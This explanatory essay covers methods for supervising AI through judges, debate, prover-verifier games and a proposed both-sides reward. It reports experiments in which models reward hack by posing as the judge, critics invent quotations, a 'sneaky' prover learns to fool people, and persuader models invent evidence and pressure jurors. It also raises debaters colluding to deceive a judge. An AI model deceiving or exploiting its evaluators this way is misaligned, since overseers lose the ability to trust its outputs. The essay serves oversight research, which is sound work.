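A jury's members have to differ in the weaknesses that arguers exploit, and nobody has a list of those weaknesses. *AI alignment is a human problem*, by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, names biased judgement and limited counterfactual reasoning among the main bottlenecks in supervising AI, and says that researchers have hardly examined the cognitive side of human supervision. In debate, at least, UK AISI points out that one can see which questions trained debaters put to the judge by watching them play. A developer could give a sample of those questions to a larger team with more expertise and time, and check how often the jury's answers differ from the team's.

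A unanimous verdict can also be a warning sign. The standard theory of juries treats judges' signals as independent, so each extra vote to convict makes guilt more likely. *When Consensus Acquits* argues that this changes when someone may have captured the court. Its example is the Sanhedrin, the ancient Jewish court, which under a Talmudic rule acquitted a defendant if all its judges voted to convict.

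Suppose a court has 23 judges, half of the defendants are guilty, and each honest judge independently votes correctly 80% of the time. An honest court would convict a guilty defendant unanimously only about 0.6% of the time. If one court in twenty is corrupt and always convicts unanimously, about 95% of unanimous convictions come from corrupt courts, and a defendant convicted unanimously is only 53% likely to be guilty. A vote of 18 to 5 to convict would make his guilt almost certain, because only an honest court could produce it.

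An arguer who could convince anyone of anything would also win unanimous verdicts from juries of any mix of backgrounds, but the both-sides test would expose him.

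## Using the tests as a training signal

Developers can also use the results of the both-sides test to train a model. Training on the judge's approval alone rewards the model for convincing the judge by any means, as it did in the experiments by Wen and colleagues. Developers could instead reduce the reward whenever the model would also have convinced the judge of the opposite answer.

### A both-sides reward

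Let a be the share of judges who accept the model's case for the answer it holds true. Let b be the share of a separate group of judges who accept the same model's case for the opposite answer. A simple both-sides reward is

R = a − λb,

where λ is the price of convincing a judge of the opposite. Over many questions that the model gets right, a averages out at α and b at β.

The penalty λ for accepting false claims depends on how much harm those mistakes do and how many of the claims are true. Suppose accepting a true claim gains one unit, accepting a false one loses k units, and a share π of the claims are true. If judges accept a share α of the true claims and β of the false ones, the average gain is πα − (1 − π)kβ, which is proportional to α − λβ if λ = k(1 − π)/π. When k is 1, λ is 1 if half the claims are true and 19 if only 5% are. Suppose a persuasive method convinces judges of 80%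 of true claims and 8% of false ones, and a cautious method convinces them of 10% and 0.5%. At λ = 1, the persuasive method scores 0.72 and the cautious one about 0.1. At λ = 19, the persuasive method scores −0.72 and the cautious one about 0.

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts the same question several times. Training then makes attempts that earn more than the average more likely, and the others less likely. Suppose the question is whether a short program copes with an empty list, the right answer is yes, and the judge can't run the program. With λ = 1, four attempts might come out like this:

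| Attempt | a | b | Approval alone, relative to average | Both-sides reward, relative to average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Says yes, traces the program line by line | 80% | 20% | +0.125 | +0.55 |
| Says yes, asserts it confidently | 85% | 75% | +0.175 | +0.05 |
| Says no, traces the program line by line | 30% | 70% | −0.375 | −0.45 |
| Says no, asserts it confidently | 75% | 85% | +0.075 | −0.15 |

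Training on approval alone strengthens confident assertion most and even makes the confident wrong answer more likely. Training on the both-sides reward strengthens the correct trace most and makes both wrong answers less likely.

All of these numbers come from the judges, so the developer needed no answer key. But without a key, the reward can teach the model falsehoods. On a yes-or-no question with λ = 1, switching the model's answer swaps a and b and reverses the sign of R, so the model earns most by holding whichever answer judges find easier to believe. On the counterintuitive questions described earlier, judges accept the right answer 35% of the time and the wrong one 60% of the time. The right answer then earns −0.25 and the wrong one +0.25, so with enough training, the answer the model holds true would become the answer judges prefer. With an answer key, the developer decides which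 case counts as a and which as b. The right answer still earns −0.25, but the model can't improve on that by switching sides, so it has to find a better way of arguing.

An answer key doesn't stop the model from arguing badly for the opposite answer. In the second attempt, it could raise its reward from 0.10 to 0.85 by writing nonsense for "no". Rewarding the false case separately for convincing the judge would fix this, but then nothing in the true case affects b, so subtracting λb doesn't change how the model learns to write the true case. The subtraction has an effect only if the two cases share something that training can change. This could be the judge, or a format, such as the line-by-line trace, that the model must choose before a rival argues the opposite in the same format.

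### Training the judge as well

In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained both the arguer, a large model called the prover, and the judge, a smaller model called the verifier, on school mathematics problems with known answers. The prover was randomly assigned to be "helpful" and write correct solutions or "sneaky" and write wrong ones, and in both roles it had to convince the verifier. Solutions that fitted the role always received a higher reward than those that didn't, and among those that fitted, more convincing solutions received a higher reward.

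A rule of this kind could give two points for fitting the assigned role, plus the verifier's score, which ranges from 0 to 1. A sneaky prover would then earn 2.3 for a wrong solution with a score of 0.3, but at most 1 for a correct solution. It would therefore do best by writing wrong solutions that convince the verifier. In each round, the researchers first trained the verifier on labelled solutions from earlier rounds, then trained the prover against it.

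The ideal outcome is both complete and sound. *Completeness* means that the helpful prover always writes correct solutions and the verifier accepts them all. *Soundness* means that the verifier rejects every wrong solution that any prover of the same kind could write. These correspond to an α of 100% and a β of zero. Kirchner and colleagues prove that, for idealised provers with no limits, achieving both is equivalent to reaching the equilibrium of a game in which the verifier moves first. The proof doesn't cover real models, so the researchers looked for improvement rather than the ideal outcome.

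The verifier became harder to fool over the rounds. People with limited time, who had no part in the training, became more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions but less accurate at judging the sneaky prover's. Assuming that most of the helpful solutions were correct, both α and β rose for these people, so the training did not clearly improve the likelihood ratio for them. A prover trained only to be correct solved more problems, but people found its solutions harder to check. The researchers call the accuracy lost by training for checkable solutions a *legibility tax*.

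### Scoring rules and wiggle room

Prover-verifier training needs an answer key, which doesn't exist for the questions where an overseer needs the most help. A more ambitious proposal needs no answer key because AI systems write the scoring rules. An arguer breaks its case into a network of small steps. Reviewers, or a model that predicts what reviewers would say, judge each step separately, ideally without knowing which conclusion the network supports. A scoring rule combines these verdicts into one score.

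Other AI systems then try to build high-scoring networks for contradictory conclusions. The rule's *wiggle room* is the extent to which they succeed. For a claim X, one could measure it as the lower of the best score anyone achieves for X and the best score anyone achieves for not-X. If those scores are 90 and 85, the evaluator can learn almost nothing about X from a high score. If they are 90 and 20, the rule at least clearly favors one conclusion.

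The AI systems that write the rules earn reward for leaving little wiggle room. A system could do this dishonestly by writing a rule that gives high scores only to conclusions it favours. The proposal therefore requires each rule to be short and to contain only general questions about each step, such as whether the wording is clear. No part of a rule may test for what the network as a whole is about.

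A rule that tracks the truth must have low wiggle room, because X and not-X can't both be true, and a rule that gives high scores to both is misleading about at least one. But low wiggle room isn't sufficient, because a rule can be consistently wrong. If nearly all reviewers make the usual mistake about the Monty Hall problem, arguments that switching makes no difference will score highly and arguments for switching will not. The rule will then have almost no wiggle room and still give the wrong answer.

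The proposal partly answers this by repeating the test one level up. Different systems write different rules within the same limits, and other systems check whether a network that scores highly under one rule contradicts a network that scores highly under another. If one system can write a rule that favours the conclusion it wants, a rival can probably write one that favours the opposite conclusion, and the contradiction exposes both. The developer can also test the rules on conclusions that someone can check, such as what a program will output. But every rule relies on the same reviewers, so a mistake that they all make and nobody can check survives at every level. The scheme also assumes, but cannot guarantee, that the AI systems try equally hard to argue for X and for not-X.

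### Training debaters

In debate training, an opponent argues against each answer and gets a higher reward when the judge rejects it. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained a small model, Llama3-8B, to debate questions about short stories. The judge could read only the passages the debaters quoted, and each debater's reward was the judge's confidence in its side. The debaters' training used no answer key, although the researchers had first trained the judge on human verdicts from earlier experiments. Judges were four percentage points more accurate after debates between the trained models. Training models to persuade the same judge without an opponent produced no such gain.

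To compare two debaters, the researchers had them debate each question twice, swapping sides in between, and chose the winner by the judge's average confidence over both rounds, so a debater couldn't win just by getting the easier side. They also had to correct the judge before training consultants against it, because the original judge agreed with the consultant 72% of the time even though half of the consultants were wrong.

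Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, ran a harder test at Google DeepMind. RLAIF, reinforcement learning from AI feedback, is RLHF with an AI judge in place of human raters. *Reward hacking* means learning to exploit mistakes in the reward instead of doing the task. The researchers trained a model comparable to Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition-style mathematics, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. In the baseline, the model wrote a solution and earned the share of eight judge votes in its favour. In debate, the model also played a critic, which attacked the solution and earned the remaining share. If six of the eight votes favoured the solution, the solver earned 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The researchers had an answer key but used it only to measure the results.

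They tracked the judge's reliability with the *Matthews correlation coefficient*. If p is the share of solutions that are right and q the share the judge accepts, it can be written as

MCC = (α − β) × √[p(1 − p) / (q(1 − q))].

When half the solutions are right and the judge accepts half of them, this equals α − β, the average both-sides reward with λ = 1.

In the baseline, the coefficient fell steadily. The reward kept rising while the share of correct solutions peaked and then declined. The solver learned to insert comments in which it posed as the judge or the critic, about 90% of the time when training was 30% complete and almost always by 60%. Meanwhile, the judge's replies shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

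With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer, and the solver's accuracy rose and then held steady. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% in the baseline and 77.3% when the researchers trained on the answer key. The two-point gain is small, and the researchers admit that their statistics are overconfident because they treat repeated attempts at one question as independent. The steadiness matters more because a developer without an answer key can't see when accuracy peaks, so she wouldn't know when to stop training the baseline.

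The critic didn't learn to be honest. The researchers told it to confirm correct solutions, but the reward overrode this instruction, and late in training it rarely conceded. It pointed out real gaps but also quibbled about the wording of problems. When the researchers weakened the judge by removing its hidden reasoning and limiting its replies to under fifty words, the critic invented quotations from the solutions, and the judge often believed them. Giving the solver a rebuttal helped with the weakened judge but made no difference with the standard one.

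In preliminary runs with no length limit, the critic wrote longer and longer attacks and won almost every debate, because the judge favoured long answers. Limits of 50 to 150 words stopped this, but they might also stop a critic from explaining a subtle mistake.

In a post also called *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton partly defend the critic's behaviour. They argue that because a developer keeps only the solver's first answer, the critic can act like a defence lawyer who makes the strongest case whatever the facts are. They accept that it may lie. But they consider its capital letters and talk of "catastrophic" flaws closer to judge hacking than to good advocacy, and they say the solver's accuracy collapsed in the runs without limits.

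The solver can improve even while the verdicts get worse. Suppose 90% of its solutions are right, and the judge accepts 90% of the right ones and 50% of the wrong ones. The critic then learns to attack everything, and the acceptance rates fall to 40% and 10%. The judge's accuracy falls from 86% to 45%. But a right solution still earns 0.3 more on average than a wrong one, so the solver gains by being right.

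Something like this may have happened in a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026). According to Kenton and colleagues, the solver's accuracy rose while the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious criticism. They add that the model could already solve most of its easier problems at the start. That would leave a critic few real mistakes to find.

They also tried training a critic on the answer key, against a fixed solver. The critic learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones when it was rewarded for its own verdict, but it improved only slowly when it was rewarded for bringing the judge to the right verdict. Knowing the truth was therefore not enough to convince this judge of it, and better critics might not raise the limit on what debate training can achieve.

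### Training a persuader without an opponent

Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, studied what happens when a model is rewarded almost entirely for how far it moves the judge. They used 1,221 criminal trials from the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, each with a fixed list of evidence. A small model always played the prosecutor, and a larger one played a juror who reported how likely she was to convict after each of three exchanges. The reward was the total rise in that likelihood, plus a little for correct formatting.

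With a juror who started at 10%, training increased the average rise from 49 to 86 percentage points for one prosecutor model and from 37 to 86 for another, so the juror ended at about 96% on average. One prosecutor invented about one piece of evidence per trial before training and more than six after it. An AI auditor also found more misrepresentation of real evidence and more pressure on the juror to change her mind after training. The inventions carried over to tasks the models hadn't been trained on, such as persuading a buyer to view a house.

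If 10% of defendants really were guilty, a juror who reasoned correctly from truthful evidence would give an average probability of guilt of 10% across all defendants. But the researchers chose the 10% figure, so it isn't evidence of how many defendants were guilty, and the model never argued for the defence. The experiment therefore can't show how much of the shift was legitimate. A both-sides version would have the same model argue for acquittal before a second juror who started from the same belief.

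Some honest tactics, such as appeals to logic, also went with larger shifts. The reward didn't distinguish them from dishonest ones, so training was free to strengthen whichever were easiest to find. The researchers tried several remedies:

- *Instructions and honest examples.* These reduced dishonest tactics at first, but the models soon went back to them under training. Their hidden reasoning showed that they knew which tactics the instructions forbade.
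- *A penalty of 0.3 for each dishonest tactic the auditor found.* This cut the tactics per trial by more than half, but the prosecutors' persuasiveness rose by only about a quarter. The penalty worked better on coercion than on distortion of the facts.
- *Training the model to recognise invented evidence.* It became nearly perfect at this and used dishonest tactics about as often as before.

Combining instructions, examples from a stronger model and the penalty gave the best trade-off. But this kind of penalty depends on an auditor and a list of tactics, and Cai and colleagues found that plain explanations misled AI judges about as effectively as manipulative ones. Subtracting b needs no such list, because b counts any way of convincing the judge of the opposite.

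### How the score can come apart from the truth

*Goodhart's law* is the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what people chose it for once they optimise it. This can happen to the both-sides reward, because a model can raise it without becoming more truthful.

A low β may reflect weak effort on the false side. To check, the developer can briefly train a copy of the model on false cases only, with the judge's acceptance as its sole reward. If β jumps from 15% to 45%, for example, weak effort explains the low figure. Debate has the same weakness. Brown-Cohen and Kenton warn that it gives an accurate signal only if both sides try as hard as they can, and that models that are already somewhat misaligned could collude to fool the judge. They suggest starting from models that aren't yet misaligned enough to collude.

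A model that can choose its claims may drift towards ones that are easy to defend. In the DeepMind baseline, for example, the solver sometimes declared a problem flawed instead of solving it. Suppose the gap between α and β is 0.8 on easy questions and 0.1 on hard ones. If the model moves from half easy questions to 90% easy ones, its average gap rises from 0.45 to 0.73, even though it has not improved on either kind. Testing on a fixed set of questions and reporting the gap separately for each kind would expose this, as would counting how often the model refuses, hedges or disputes the question.

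The judge can also learn to reject almost everything. Suppose α falls from 80% to 20% and β from 40% to 4%. The likelihood ratio rises from 2 to 5, but the judge now rejects four true claims in five, and d′, which measures how well it tells true claims from false ones, falls from about 1.1 to 0.9. *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion* (2024) found a real case of over-correction. Models trained only to resist being talked out of right answers got better at that, but lost the ability to accept a correction when they were wrong. Models trained to do both did best overall. A developer should therefore track α and d′ as well as the ratio, and test how often the judge gives up a wrong answer after hearing a sound argument.

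The developer may also have defined "the same method" too narrowly, which is a practical form of the generality problem. Once she rewards line-by-line traces, for example, the model will learn to write its falsehoods as traces, like the arguer who learned that his evaluator gave credit for calculations. She can check for this by measuring β again with an arguer who is free to use any style and to write as many drafts as the trained model can.

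New questions on their own won't always reveal the problem. In the DeepMind experiments, gains in reward from an AI judge carried over to unseen questions better than gains from training on the answer key. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a judge's exploitable mistakes may be the same on every question, whereas mathematical skill is more specific. If so, a model that had learned to fool the judge would keep earning high rewards on new questions. The developer needs either an answer key for the new questions or a judge with different weaknesses.

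### What the tests cost

A both-sides reward needs at least two cases and two verdicts for each attempt, while training on approval needs one of each. Debate training also adds overhead. In the DeepMind experiment, only half of each training batch taught the model to solve problems, and the researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep the solver and critic roles stable, so performance took longer to peak. Using separate models for the two roles would have doubled the memory needed.

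Human time is a tighter limit. To measure a β of about 8% to within two percentage points, a developer needs around 700 independent judgments. If she collects as many for α, and each judgment takes three minutes, as in Wen and colleagues' study, one measurement takes 70 hours. This is practical for a finished model but not at every training step. Brown-Cohen and Kenton also point out that a single attempt at a long task can run to millions of tokens. Developers can collect human labels in advance, but Elasky and colleagues note that this delays training and can mean the labels describe an earlier version of the model.

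The tests also require someone to produce persuasive falsehoods on purpose. The sneaky prover became better at fooling people, and it was the same model as the helpful prover, with one instruction separating the two roles. A developer who trains a model to argue well for the false side, so that she can measure β accurately, has built a tool for deception. She has to control access to the model and its output, which could otherwise end up in later training data. Using separate models would keep the skill out of the one she releases. If people take part, she should correct any false beliefs afterwards, and may have to check that the correction worked.

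Refusals bias the comparison, as they did for GPT-4o in the study by Costello and colleagues, and training on it would reward the model for refusing. If a refusal to argue the false side counts as b = 0, a model whose case for its own answer convinces 80% of judges gets the full 0.80 by refusing. The developer should treat a refused case as missing, or have a willing arguer of similar skill write it. But training the model not to refuse false cases may also weaken its refusals elsewhere.

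### Auditing a model and training one

The same test gives better evidence in an audit than in training. In an audit, the developer measures α and β on a model that had no chance to adapt to the test, using questions, judges and false-side arguers that played no part in its training. If she trains on the result, she can't tell from a better score whether the model became more truthful or found a gap in the test. The DeepMind researchers trained their model on the judge's votes, and could see it fooling the judge only because they had kept the answer key out of training.

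An audit loses some of this advantage if she uses it to choose between models. With 1,400 judgments, chance alone moves the measured gap between α and β by about two percentage points. If she audits 20 equally good models and picks the one with the best score, that score will be about 3.5 points too high on average. She may also pick the model that best exploits the audit's judges. The chosen model therefore needs a second audit with new questions and new judges.

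Audits are also useful before training starts. *When does debate help a weak judge?* recommends testing, for each new kind of task, whether the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and whether the judge checks claims itself instead of taking the critic's word. Both conditions went with success in the experiments by Elasky and colleagues.

All of these audits need some questions with known answers, which many important tasks lack. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* calls a task *fuzzy* if it has no clear standard of success. It focuses on fuzzy tasks where human judgment is also systematically wrong, such as deciding how much an experiment on one AI model reveals about another. It suggests two substitutes. One is a task that experts can judge and non-experts can't, with experts supplying the answer key and non-experts acting as judges. The other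 is research that people finished after the model's training data ends, so the result is known but the model hasn't seen it.

Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest replacing the answer key with a stronger AI model that takes no part in training. This is cheaper than paying experts, but AI judges often make the same mistakes, so an arguer that has learned to exploit one judge may also fool the stronger model.

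None of these substitutes shows directly that a model will behave the same way on the task the developer cares about. A model might learn to predict the results of existing honesty tests, for example, and still be bad at designing a new test that reveals dishonesty. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* points out that nobody can measure how well a skill transfers to a task without a way of judging performance on that task. An auditor also has to assume transfer when she carries α and β over from one kind of question to another, but she can at least report which questions they came from, whereas training builds the assumption into the model.
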